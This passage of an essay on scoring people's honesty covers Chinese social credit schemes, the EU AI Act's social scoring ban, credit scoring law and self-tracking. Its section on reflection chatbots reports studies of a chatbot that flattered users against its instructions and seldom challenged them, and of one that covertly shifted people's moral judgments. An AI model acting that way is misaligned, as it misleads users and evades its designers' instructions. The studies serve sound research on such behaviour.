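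Sesame Credit is the best-known commercial score. It comes from the business group around Alibaba, the online shopping company, and grew out of a 2015 trial in which the central bank let eight companies use their own data to rate people's credit. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a report by the German think tank MERICS, treats Sesame Credit as separate from the official system, which excludes private technology companies. But the two have sometimes overlapped, because Sesame Credit took points from people who defaulted on court fines.

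City schemes that score individuals come closest to the popular idea of social credit, but most of China's nearly 700 cities have none. Chen and Grossklags found 56 local schemes in early 2024, one covering the province of Hainan and the rest in single cities. Liu and Rona-Tas counted only 19. The counts probably differ because Liu and Rona-Tas looked for schemes that combine rewards with punishments, while most of the 56 concentrate on rewards and a few had no clear scoring method yet. Someone who lives in one of these cities and works in another may have two scores. Ten cities agreed in 2022 to work towards recognising each other's scores, so local schemes could eventually be linked without a national one.

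### How points work in Rongcheng

The NDRC (China's economic planning agency) and the People's Bank of China (2017) selected Rongcheng, a small coastal city in Shandong province, as one of the first 12 model cities for social credit. Every adult started with 1,000 points and could gain or lose points in more than 200 ways. The total determined each resident's grade, from AAA down to D. According to econlife (2018), an economics blog, residents lost 5 points for a traffic ticket, gained 30 for a heroic act, and received an automatic C for drunk driving. Most people had an A.

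In the villages around the city, people recorded good deeds with pen and paper. For *The complex reality of China's social credit system*, a 2019 report in the South China Morning Post, Gan followed Yang Qiuyun, one of ten "information gatherers" in a single village, who made the rounds daily. One villager earned 2 points for spending eight hours putting up a basketball hoop, and another earned 30 for giving the village a television worth 3,000 yuan (about $445). At that rate, a villager who couldn't afford such a gift would have to work for 120 hours to earn as many points. Two people got 10 points each for having a son in the army, which is weak evidence of their own character. Villagers lost points for littering or for neglecting their elderly parents.

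Every month Yang added up the scores on an old calculator. Stars and flags then went up beside villagers' names on public notice boards, and the village committee gave high scorers more rice, cooking oil and cash. In Bénabou and Tirole's terms, the village had made good deeds visible and profitable, so those deeds revealed less about who was generous. In the city itself, Gan met few people who had heard of their score, so it can hardly have changed their behaviour.

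Liu and Rona-Tas describe a scheme like Rongcheng's in more detail. In the model city they studied, which they call "Meritown", adults also start at 1,000 points and fall into grades from AAA to D. The city's 2019 rulebook has 124 rules that reward conduct and 265 that punish it. Traffic police, banks and other agencies send in data, and staff of village and neighbourhood committees report things like how people dispose of rubbish. Residents with AAA get perks such as cheaper heating, while the police monitor those with a D. Residents can appeal online.

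About two thirds of the offences in the rulebook were already against a law or regulation, so the scheme often adds a second penalty to an existing one. The rest extend the city's authority to conduct that no law or regulation prohibited. Teachers lose 20 points for private tutoring, and a company head can lose 50 if the firm goes bankrupt. Among the 71 most serious offences, the largest group is political, and two thirds of the political offences involve petitioning the local government, which is legal. A low score may therefore mean that someone complained about an official. During the pandemic the city added 100 points for helping with disease control and deducted 10 for not wearing a mask, so a person's score could change substantially between 2019 and 2020 because the rules had changed.

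Meritown's rules also combine very different acts in a single total, so a resident who loses 50 points for abusing a family member can earn them back with 300 hours of volunteering. Rural residents face 28 per cent of the penalties and get 6 per cent of the reward opportunities, while urban residents face 12 per cent of the penalties and get 48 per cent of the opportunities.

### How much of it uses AI

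The best-documented city schemes use very little AI. Changde, for example, adds 20 points for a donation to charity and deducts 30 for smoking where it is banned. Anyone with the rulebook could check the total, whereas Ruth couldn't check a score from her assistant. Hangzhou's scheme, which has more than five million registered users, seems to use a more complex model. The city has set up a big data laboratory to refine the model but doesn't publish how it works. MERICS called social credit the least digitised of China's technology-driven monitoring schemes because it depends so heavily on human reports and decisions.

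This could change if agencies combine social ratings with AI and large amounts of data, a possibility Lin's study examines. Lin expects better predictions of risk and more efficient services, and cites a platform in Anhui province that already pools government data to find poor people who need help. But Lin also warns that agencies could start monitoring people's behaviour generally, and that ratings with no direct legal force can still affect someone's healthcare or chances of a loan. An AI system could do Yang's rounds in every village at once, without relying on villagers to report things like the basketball hoop.

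### Whether people approve, and whether they behave better

Judging by surveys, social credit is popular in China. *Rating Citizens with China's Social Credit System* describes high acceptance and suggests that Chinese citizens may expect less privacy than people in liberal democracies. In 2018 the political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users, and 80 per cent approved of social credit systems while 1 per cent disapproved. Approval was strongest among older, richer, better-educated and urban people. Some respondents may have been reluctant to criticise a government policy, but Kostka found that many saw the systems as a way to make life fairer and fill gaps in regulation.

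That support depends partly on what people know. In a 2022 experiment by Xu, Kostka and Cao, 750 Chinese college students read different descriptions of social credit. Those who learned that the government could use it for repression supported it less, while reading about its benefits for social order did not raise support. This fits with the earlier surveys if many of those who approved were thinking of fraudsters and bad debtors rather than petitioners.

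It is much less clear whether points make people more honest. A Rongcheng businessman told a reporter in 2018 that drivers began stopping at pedestrian crossings for fear of losing points, and later did so out of habit. His account fits Aristotle's view that people become virtuous by practising virtuous acts. But it is one man's impression, and stopping at a crossing is an easy habit to acquire and to police.

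Volunteering is a better test of motives, but Meritown's rules make it hard to interpret. Ordinary residents earn 2 points for every 10 hours. Public servants must earn bonus points each year to stay eligible for promotion, and since 2020 only volunteering has counted. This rule may well increase volunteering, but it also makes a public servant's hours weak evidence of generosity. Liu and Rona-Tas analysed the rules, spent time in three communities and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials. These methods are good for learning how a scheme works, but they can't show how much people would volunteer without it.

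Researchers could test whether points affect honesty by comparing cities that introduced them with similar cities that did not. They would need to measure conduct that earns no points, such as returning lost wallets, both before and after the points began. Without this comparison, a city's rising scores may reflect better behaviour, new rules or residents who have learned what to report.

### Chinese policy since 2025

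China's central government has tried to limit local scoring schemes without ending them. In March 2025 the Communist Party's leadership and the State Council issued *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System* (2025), which sets out 23 measures. Cities may still score individuals, but the guidelines describe the scores only as a reference for offering incentives. They forbid cities to include private information or anything that isn't "credit information" in the scores.

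The strength of that ban depends on what counts as credit information. Chen and Grossklags found that local regulations define social credit as meeting legal and contractual obligations, but let cities collect information about almost every part of life. A city could argue that a villager's neglect of his parents is credit information because Chinese law requires adult children to support their parents.

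The guidelines are stricter about punishment. Any measure that takes away people's rights or adds to their duties must be based on national law or on national or local regulations, not just a policy document. Agencies must publish the conditions for entering and leaving a blacklist, and must remove people who have put things right. But the guidelines also call for new blacklists, including for the property market, the internet and recruitment. People on a list of serious offenders can lose access to government funds, tax breaks and civil service jobs.

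Most of the later changes concern companies. Rules on "credit repair", the removal of bad records, took effect in April 2026, according to *Corporate Reputation in China*, a page by the law firm CMS. In March 2026 the State Council published an *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026), so businesses are closer than citizens to having a standard national rating. The 2025 guidelines also call for a national social credit law. NPC Observer's page on the bill, *Social Credit System Development Law*, listed it as not yet enacted in January 2026. In May 2026, Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) led with other bills, such as those on healthcare and childcare.

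### The European ban on social scoring

The European Union took a different approach and prohibited some uses of scores outright. Article 5(1)(c) of its AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain that a practice is illegal only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
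2. The system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time by their social behaviour or by their personal characteristics, including ones it has inferred or predicted.
3. The score leads, or could lead, to worse treatment that is unrelated to the context the data came from, or that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did.

The Commission reads most of these terms broadly. A score can be a number, a ranking or a label, so a note such as "User is dishonest" could qualify. Worse treatment doesn't have to cause harm, and an extra inspection is enough. Having a human make the final decision doesn't make the practice legal if the AI's score played a sufficiently important part. Calling the treatment a reward doesn't make it legal either, because a reward for some people can mean worse treatment for others. That could matter for European schemes such as one that Chen and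 Grossklags mention, an app that Bologna introduced in 2022 to reward "virtuous behavior".

An example of unrelated contexts is a tax authority that uses AI to choose people for inspection partly by their social habits. The Commission's example of disproportionate treatment is a town that scores its residents' trustworthiness and withdraws benefits from those with low scores, for failings that include too little volunteering and overdue library books. The ban applies if a system either uses data from an unrelated context or treats people disproportionately. An insurer that raises a driver's premium because a device in the car recorded speeding does neither, provided the increase is proportionate to the risk.

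The town in the Commission's example sounds much like Rongcheng. But the ban covers only AI systems, and the AI Act does not treat a program as AI if it only applies rules that people wrote. A European village that copied Yang's notebook and calculator would therefore probably not break Article 5(1)(c), however unfair its rules were. It would still have to comply with laws on privacy and discrimination.

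Much ordinary scoring remains legal. A bank may score a customer's creditworthiness from her income, expenses and debts if it follows consumer protection law. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive forbids lenders from using social network information or sensitive data, such as health data, for this purpose. The ban also doesn't cover star ratings of drivers and holiday hosts, which only add up individual customers' opinions, unless an AI system combines the ratings with other information to judge the person. A shop may offer faster refunds to customers who rarely return things, as long as everyone else can still use the standard process.

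The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities have had the power to enforce the ban since August 2025. As of early 2026, none had announced any action over social scoring, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Until there are cases, it is hard to say how different two contexts must be to count as unrelated.

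### Predicting crime from personality

Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely by profiling her or assessing her personality. The reasoning is that people should be judged by what they have done. Another reason, illustrated by the example of 1,000 employees, is that most of the people such a test flags could be innocent.

The word "solely" limits the ban. If the police investigated Ruth for fraud because an AI system rated her as dishonest, that would very likely be illegal. But suppose a client complains that she kept an overpayment, the bank statement confirms it, and a detective uses AI to help examine her accounts. The ban doesn't apply, because the detective already has verifiable facts that link Ruth to a possible crime. An agency can't avoid the ban by adding a token fact to a personality score, because the Commission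 says any additional evidence must be real, substantial and meaningful.

### The SCHUFA ruling

European data protection law also limits automated scores, including many that the AI Act allows. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan by comparing her with people who have similar characteristics, and sells the result to banks and other businesses. After a bank rejected her loan application, one person asked SCHUFA to explain her score, and it gave her only general information.

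Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. SCHUFA argued that only the bank made decisions. But in December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people could be left without legal protection, because the agency would claim to have decided nothing and the bank would be unable to explain the score.

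A company may still make such decisions with a person's explicit consent, for example, but must then let her contest the result and have a human review it. In a later case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court ruled that people are entitled to a meaningful explanation of the procedure and principles that produced their score.

### Three uses of Ruth's honesty score

Suppose Ruth lives in the EU and her AI assistant has given her 82 out of 100 for honesty, based on a year of messages and payments. The assistant has evaluated her social behaviour over time, so whether Article 5(1)(c) of the EU AI Act prohibits the score depends on how anyone treats her because of it.

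If the assistant stores Ruth's score without sharing or using it, nobody treats her worse and the ban doesn't apply. But the assistant might judge her unreliable because of the June dinner excuse, then refuse to help with her invoices unless she supplies proof. It would then be treating her worse at work because of something that happened between friends, which could well meet the ban's conditions. The developer would be safer if other parts of the product couldn't read the score. Ruth could also demand to see the score under the GDPR, since it is her personal data.

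**The assistant shows her the score.** Ruth asked for it, and only she sees it. A low number might upset her, but it would be hard to argue that this is worse treatment. The AI Act also doesn't regulate people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so Ruth doesn't breach it by asking. Showing her the score is probably legal, but it could still change her motives and ideals, which the ban does not address. The legal position would change if landlords began to ask applicants for a screenshot of their score. A landlord who rejected Ruth for a low score would be treating her worse on the basis of her private messages, and the Commission says that the ban can apply even when one organisation produces a score and another uses it.

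**The developer sells the score to a lender.** This is the clearest case. If the lender refuses Ruth a loan or charges her more because of the score, her excuse to a friend has affected her access to credit. The Commission gives a similar example of a credit agency that uses unrelated personal characteristics to decide on housing loans. Both the developer and the lender could be liable. The consent box Ruth ticked wouldn't protect them, because Article 5(1)(c) has no exception for consent. Presenting the scheme as a discount for honest customers might not protect them either.

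The developer could try to sell a narrower score, such as one for how reliably Ruth pays her bills, calculated only from her income, spending and debts. That could be lawful credit scoring, but it would no longer measure honesty. If the lender relied heavily on the score, the SCHUFA ruling would make the developer responsible for an automated decision, and Ruth could ask how the developer had calculated it. If a language model had produced the score directly from her bank statements, the developer might find that question very hard to answer.

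## Uses of character measurement that limit the damage

A lender that can't use Ruth's honesty score will still judge her honesty, perhaps by her clothes, accent or handshake. Employers judge applicants, voters judge politicians, and people judge each other on first dates. Sun and Schwitzgebel accept that such judgments are probably very inaccurate and that racial stereotypes bias them. A tested measure could therefore be far from perfect and still be fairer than these judgments.

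Measuring character might also protect people from fraud. Sun and Schwitzgebel quote a 2014 review by Cohen and Morse, who advise organisations to avoid people of low moral character "lest one be cheated, defrauded, or betrayed by them". A client who hands over his accounts would like to know whether his bookkeeper, Ruth, is honest, and if she is, she would like to be able to prove it.

The first of Sun and Schwitzgebel's two replies is that a scientific label makes people too confident. A loan officer who dislikes Ruth's handshake may realise that this is only an impression and ask for a reference, but if a screen shows a low honesty score, he may not ask for one.

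Second, a shared instrument makes the same mistake everywhere. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly turn away one honest applicant in five. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten turn away an honest applicant like Ruth is 0.2 to the power of 10, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same score and the same cut-off, the chance is one in five. The lenders make the same number of mistakes in both cases, but with the shared score they all turn away the same honest people.

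Many real lenders share the same prejudices, so their mistakes are not independent. Someone who meets the same stereotype at every bank would gain from a measure free of it, so the second reply is weaker in her case. But a developer would first have to show that the measure was free of the stereotype, which is hard if the model learned from people's ratings.

### Five recommendations

Sun and Schwitzgebel don't conclude that researchers should stop measuring morality. They make five recommendations:

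1. Draw on a range of philosophical, religious and cultural traditions when designing a measure.
2. State the values and assumptions built into it.
3. Make it easy for other people to understand how it reaches its results.
4. Measure something specific, and claim no more than that.
5. Consider what is at stake before acting on a result.

Explaining the scoring, as the third recommendation advises, also teaches people how to look good. Sun and Schwitzgebel rely on the fifth recommendation to reduce this problem, since people have little reason to cheat if nobody draws conclusions about individuals. A developer who published the scoring rule but still sold individual scores would be inviting people to game it.

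Crude character ratings are good enough when little is at stake, as in an entertaining list that ranks Gandhi above Mussolini. Using ratings in hiring would require a much more accurate measure, if any measure could justify it. Sun and Schwitzgebel leave open whether an imperfect measure might be better than nothing in a few serious cases, such as judging political candidates, where it would be one factor among many.

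### Who sees the result and what they do with it

The table shows which of the four kinds of corruption each of four designs is likely to cause: gaming, shifted effort, changed motives and a narrowed idea of the virtue. The ratings are judgments based on evidence about incentives and observation, because nobody has tested the designs against each other.

| Design | Who sees the result | What follows | Mostly avoids | Leaves |
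|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private feedback | The user who asked for it | Whatever she decides | Gaming | Shifted effort, changed motives, narrowed ideas |
| Group averages | Researchers | Findings about a group | All four, if nobody gains from the result | Gaming and shifted effort, if somebody does |
| Narrow check in one role | An employer or client | Correction or discipline | Gaming, narrowed ideas | Shifted effort, changed motives |
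| Portable score | Anyone who asks for it | Jobs, loans, dates | None | All four |

Showing a score only to the person it describes removes most of the reason to game it, because they would be fooling only themselves. They might still do so to protect their self-image. Group averages are safer, as long as nobody in the group gains from a higher average. A head teacher whose pay depends on the school's average, for example, would have a reason to game it.

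A narrow check looks at one kind of conduct in one job. An accountancy firm might check every quarter whether its bookkeepers have returned clients' overpayments. A bookkeeper who returns them only to pass the check has still done what the clients wanted, so the check is hard to game. If the firm reports "overpayments returned" rather than "integrity", the check is also unlikely to change anyone's idea of honesty. But staff may neglect duties that the firm doesn't check, such as warning a client about a bad contract, and may rely on the firm to notice mistakes.

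Portable scores are the most dangerous. *Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals* (Purcell and Bonnefon, 2023) suggests that people might let private companies certify their moral scores for use on CVs or dating profiles. Sharing a score would start out voluntary but might not stay that way. Suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that employers assume anyone who doesn't show a score is average, at 50. Everyone above 50 then gains by showing theirs. The people who still hide their scores now average 25, so everyone above 25 gains by showing theirs, and this continues until almost everyone does. People could still keep their scores private, but employers would take that as a bad sign. The EU's ban on social scoring may stop employers from acting on such scores where it applies, but people elsewhere may have little protection.

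### Whether people would accept moral scores

Purcell and Bonnefon asked a representative sample of 446 British adults how acceptable it would be for AI to score 17 traits.

| Kind of trait | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 40% | 26% |
| Mental health | 49% | 24% |
| Other | 35% | 29% |

The remaining third or so were neutral about moral traits, so opposition was common but far from universal. People found scoring more acceptable for traits they thought AI could score well. They also objected more to scoring bad traits, such as racism, than good ones, such as benevolence.

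Some people object because they think their morals are unusual. Purcell and Bonnefon used 131,015 people's answers to a questionnaire about care, fairness, loyalty and authority. They split people into high and low on each of the four, which gives 16 moral profiles, and counted how common each profile was. Then 495 new participants filled in the questionnaire, saw their profile and guessed which bar on an unlabelled chart showed how common it was. Of the 495, 88 per cent guessed too low. A second group, who could earn money for a correct guess, also tended to guess too low.

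Most people have common profiles, so even random guesses about how common their profile is would be too low more often than too high. That explains part of this result, but random guessing would not explain why so few people thought their profile was among the most common.

Participants in a further study of 506 people tended to think that AI would score unusual profiles less accurately. The more strongly they believed this, the worse they expected AI to do with their own profile. Purcell and Bonnefon conclude that resistance may persist even if the technology improves. They didn't ask about particular uses, such as hiring, or compare AI with human judges, and public opinion may have changed since 2023. People may also be right to distrust a score even if they are wrong to think their own morals are unusual, because a score that correlates at 0.3 with honesty will misjudge many people whose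 morals are ordinary.

### Franklin's chart

People have long examined their own characters with only a notebook. In *From The Autobiography of Benjamin Franklin Part II*, Franklin describes a plan to reach moral perfection, for which he listed thirteen virtues and gave each a short rule, such as "Use no hurtful deceit" for sincerity. He preferred many narrowly defined virtues to a few broad ones, much as Sun and Schwitzgebel prefer specific measures to general ones.

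Each page of Benjamin Franklin's book had a column for every day of the week and a row for every virtue. Each evening he put a black spot in the row of any virtue he had failed in that day. He focused on one virtue each week, so a full course took thirteen weeks and he could complete four in a year. When erasing old spots wore holes in the paper, he moved the chart to ivory leaves and wiped them clean with a wet sponge.

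Franklin was surprised to find how many faults he had, and pleased to see them diminish. He cut back to one course a year, then one every several years, and finally stopped. He never managed to be orderly. He tells of a man who wanted his whole axe polished as bright as its edge but, after turning the grindstone for a while, decided he liked a speckled axe best. Franklin thought many people give up on virtue with the same excuse. Though he fell far short of perfection, he believed the attempt had made him "a better and a happier man".

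This is one man's account, written at 78, and fewer spots could mean either fewer faults or a more lenient judge. The chart's original twelve virtues also left out humility, which Franklin added after a Quaker friend told him, with several examples, that people found him proud and overbearing. A private record covers only what its keeper chooses to look for, so Ruth might likewise learn more from the friend she put off in June than from her own notes.

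Even a private chart of virtues can lead someone to improve a proxy instead of the virtue itself. Franklin tried to cure his pride by giving up words such as "certainly" and "undoubtedly". He admitted that this gave him more of the appearance of humility than the reality, but he thought the habit won him much of his influence in public life.

### Self-tracking and Vallor's criticism

Modern self-trackers record far more than Franklin did. Gary Wolf and Kevin Kelly founded the Quantified Self movement in 2007, and its motto is "self-knowledge through numbers". Followers use watches, phones and other sensors to track things like sleep, exercise and mood. Barrera sets out the philosopher Shannon Vallor's criticism of the movement, from the 2016 book *Technology and the Virtues*.

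Vallor thinks that people who want to improve their character have to ignore most information and attend to what matters morally. A growing list of variables makes this harder, especially if nothing ranks them by importance. Vallor also thinks few enthusiasts have a clear idea of the kind of person they want to become. The moral parts of a life are also among the hardest to quantify. For example, an app might give a contented but cruel man a high score for happiness. Vallor writes that "a dataset is not a life at all", since even a complete record would cover only the past, whereas an examined life includes deciding what to do next.

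Much of this criticism doesn't apply to Franklin. He tracked thirteen virtues, concentrated on one at a time and knew what sort of man he wanted to be. Vallor also allows that self-trackers could someday use their tools for moral improvement. Ruth's assistant might follow Franklin by asking her each month which fault she wants to work on and ignoring everything else. If she chose making excuses to friends, it could ask her on Sunday evenings whether she had made any, and rely on her memory for the answer.

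### Trials of chatbots that prompt reflection

An assistant that asks such questions may not behave as its designers intend. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) examined a trial in which young adults spent four days thinking about their careers. Some talked to a chatbot running GPT-4o, and others answered nearly identical questions in a written survey. In the larger of the trial's two studies, the chatbot's users ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful about them.

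To find out why, Nepal and colleagues coded all 17,930 turns of conversation from both studies. The designers had told the chatbot not to be overly agreeable, but it praised or reassured people in about half of its turns. In the larger study they had also told it to ask gently challenging questions, but it did so in only 1.2 per cent of its turns. More than half of the participants never received a challenge. The chatbot was much better at following rules that are easy to check, such as a limit on the length of its replies.

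The praise had no detectable link to how people fared. But the people the chatbot asked most often to make a decision had the most doubts at the end. Each decision came up once in the survey, but the chatbot often asked again when someone hesitated. This doesn't prove that the pressure caused the doubt, because indecisive people would hesitate more and have more doubts anyway. This link was also the only reliable result from 32 such tests.

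The lessons for moral reflection are uncertain, since the trial was about careers and used an older model. Doubt might be a good outcome for someone who has been too sure of her own honesty. The lack of challenge is more worrying, because an assistant that reassures Ruth about every excuse won't help her examine her conscience. Nepal and colleagues suggest using a second model only to raise one counterpoint per session, and counting how many it delivers. They also recommend asking for a decision only once, so the assistant could ask Ruth whether she owes her friend an apology and then drop the subject.

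A chatbot that does challenge people could do a different kind of harm. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to change their judgments. It could make people stricter or more lenient. The effects were large (a Cohen's d of 0.74 to 1.58, where 0.8 usually counts as large) and had grown two weeks later. Conversations with a neutral chatbot didn't change people's judgments. Participants didn't notice that the first chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they found the two equally likeable and convincing.

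An ordinary assistant has no such instructions, and this was a small experiment. But an assistant that tends to excuse its user could make her more lenient without anyone intending it. If Ruth came to think that white lies don't count, she would report fewer of them, and her record would improve even though her conduct stayed the same.

### Secret tests of honesty

Secret tests avoid some of these problems because they record what a person does when she thinks nobody is checking. Ruth's record contains only two or three overpayments a year that her clients haven't noticed. A developer could create more by arranging extra payments to her account. It could also randomly choose which users to test, so that the results didn't depend on who happened to have careless clients.

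A failed test is hard to interpret because some people won't notice the money. In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 people are principled and the other 700 return unwatched money half the time. If a fifth of each group never notices the overpayment, 480 people keep the money, 200 of them by oversight. An employer who dismissed all 480 as thieves would be wrong about more than two in five of them.

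An obvious objection is that users never agreed to the test. The developer could ask them in advance to accept one secret test a year, as police officers might accept integrity tests as a condition of the job. But a user who finds three real overpayments a year would then know that about one overpayment in four is a test. This would weaken the evidence from a refund, though much of it would remain. On the earlier figures, unprincipled users would return the money about 61 per cent of the time instead of 50. One refund would therefore raise the chance that a user is principled from 30 to 41 per cent, compared with 46 per cent if the user had suspected nothing.

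How far the tester goes also matters. Leaving money where someone could take it gives her an opportunity to do wrong. Trying to make her want it is temptation, and suggesting that she take it is close to entrapment. Each is harder to justify than the last because the tester is more responsible for the wrong. An assistant could very easily make such a suggestion. If it noticed the planted $300 and asked, "Shall I leave this in your account?", it would be proposing the dishonest act it was supposed to detect.

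Courts have faced a similar problem with the police. In R v Ahmad (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada considered two cases in which officers phoned suspected dealers and asked to buy drugs. The court held that police need a reasonable suspicion before they offer someone a chance to commit a crime, and that an unverified tip about a phone number isn't enough, as the civil liberties group BCCLA explains. The court said that without this rule, police could pick people at random, invade their privacy and create crimes that would never have happened. It upheld Ahmad's conviction but halted the case against another man, Williams, because nothing he said before the officer's offer suggested that he was dealing, Global News reported.

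The ruling doesn't govern software companies, but the court saw random targeting as an abuse, while researchers want to choose people at random because this gives the best evidence about a group. The two practices differ partly in what happens to people who fail the test. A researcher who deletes the names and reports only that 48 per cent of a group kept the money still tempts people, but doesn't expose them to punishment.

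Ruth's own assistant works for her, which gives it another reason not to test her. She relies on it for a true picture of her accounts, and a planted payment would make that picture false. It would also be odd to test her honesty by deceiving her. If she found out, she might wonder whether the next overpayment was real, or whether her assistant was on her side.

### Old records, appeals and penalties in advance

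Most databases have no equivalent of the sponge Franklin used to erase old marks. Ruth may have changed since she made her excuse in June, so a fair system would give old acts less weight and eventually delete them. This would make the score less reliable. If her record gains five informative acts a year, deleting everything more than a year old would cut a four-year record from twenty acts to five and, by the earlier formula, lower the score's reliability from 0.83 to 0.56. If a fair score is too unreliable for a decision, that is a reason not to use a score for that decision.

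Ruth should also be able to contest the record. If the June restaurant bill was for her sister's takeaway, she can't correct the mistake unless she sees that the assistant counted it as a lie, so she needs a dated list of acts rather than just an honesty score of 82. But to prove her innocence to a lender, she might have to reveal her sister's address or illness, and a good liar might win an appeal that an honest but inarticulate person would lose. If the feedback were private, she wouldn't have to convince anyone else.

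Even an accurate score raises the question of whether anyone should suffer for a bad character before doing anything wrong. Sun and Schwitzgebel call this a concern about "pre-punishment" and cite a debate about it. Christopher New argued in 1992 that punishing someone in advance could be just if we knew beyond reasonable doubt that he would commit the offence. Saul Smilansky replied in 1994 that punishing people in advance fails to respect their ability to change their minds. A score with a correlation of 0.3 falls far short of the certainty that New's argument requires.

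A lender might answer that refusing a loan isn't a punishment, and that insurers already charge young drivers more before they have had an accident. That is a fair defence of mild measures, such as asking for an extra reference. But if every lender and employer rejects someone because of the same score, she may be worse off than many people who have committed fraud and paid a fine. She would also have no offence to apologise for or put right, and fewer chances to show that the score was wrong.
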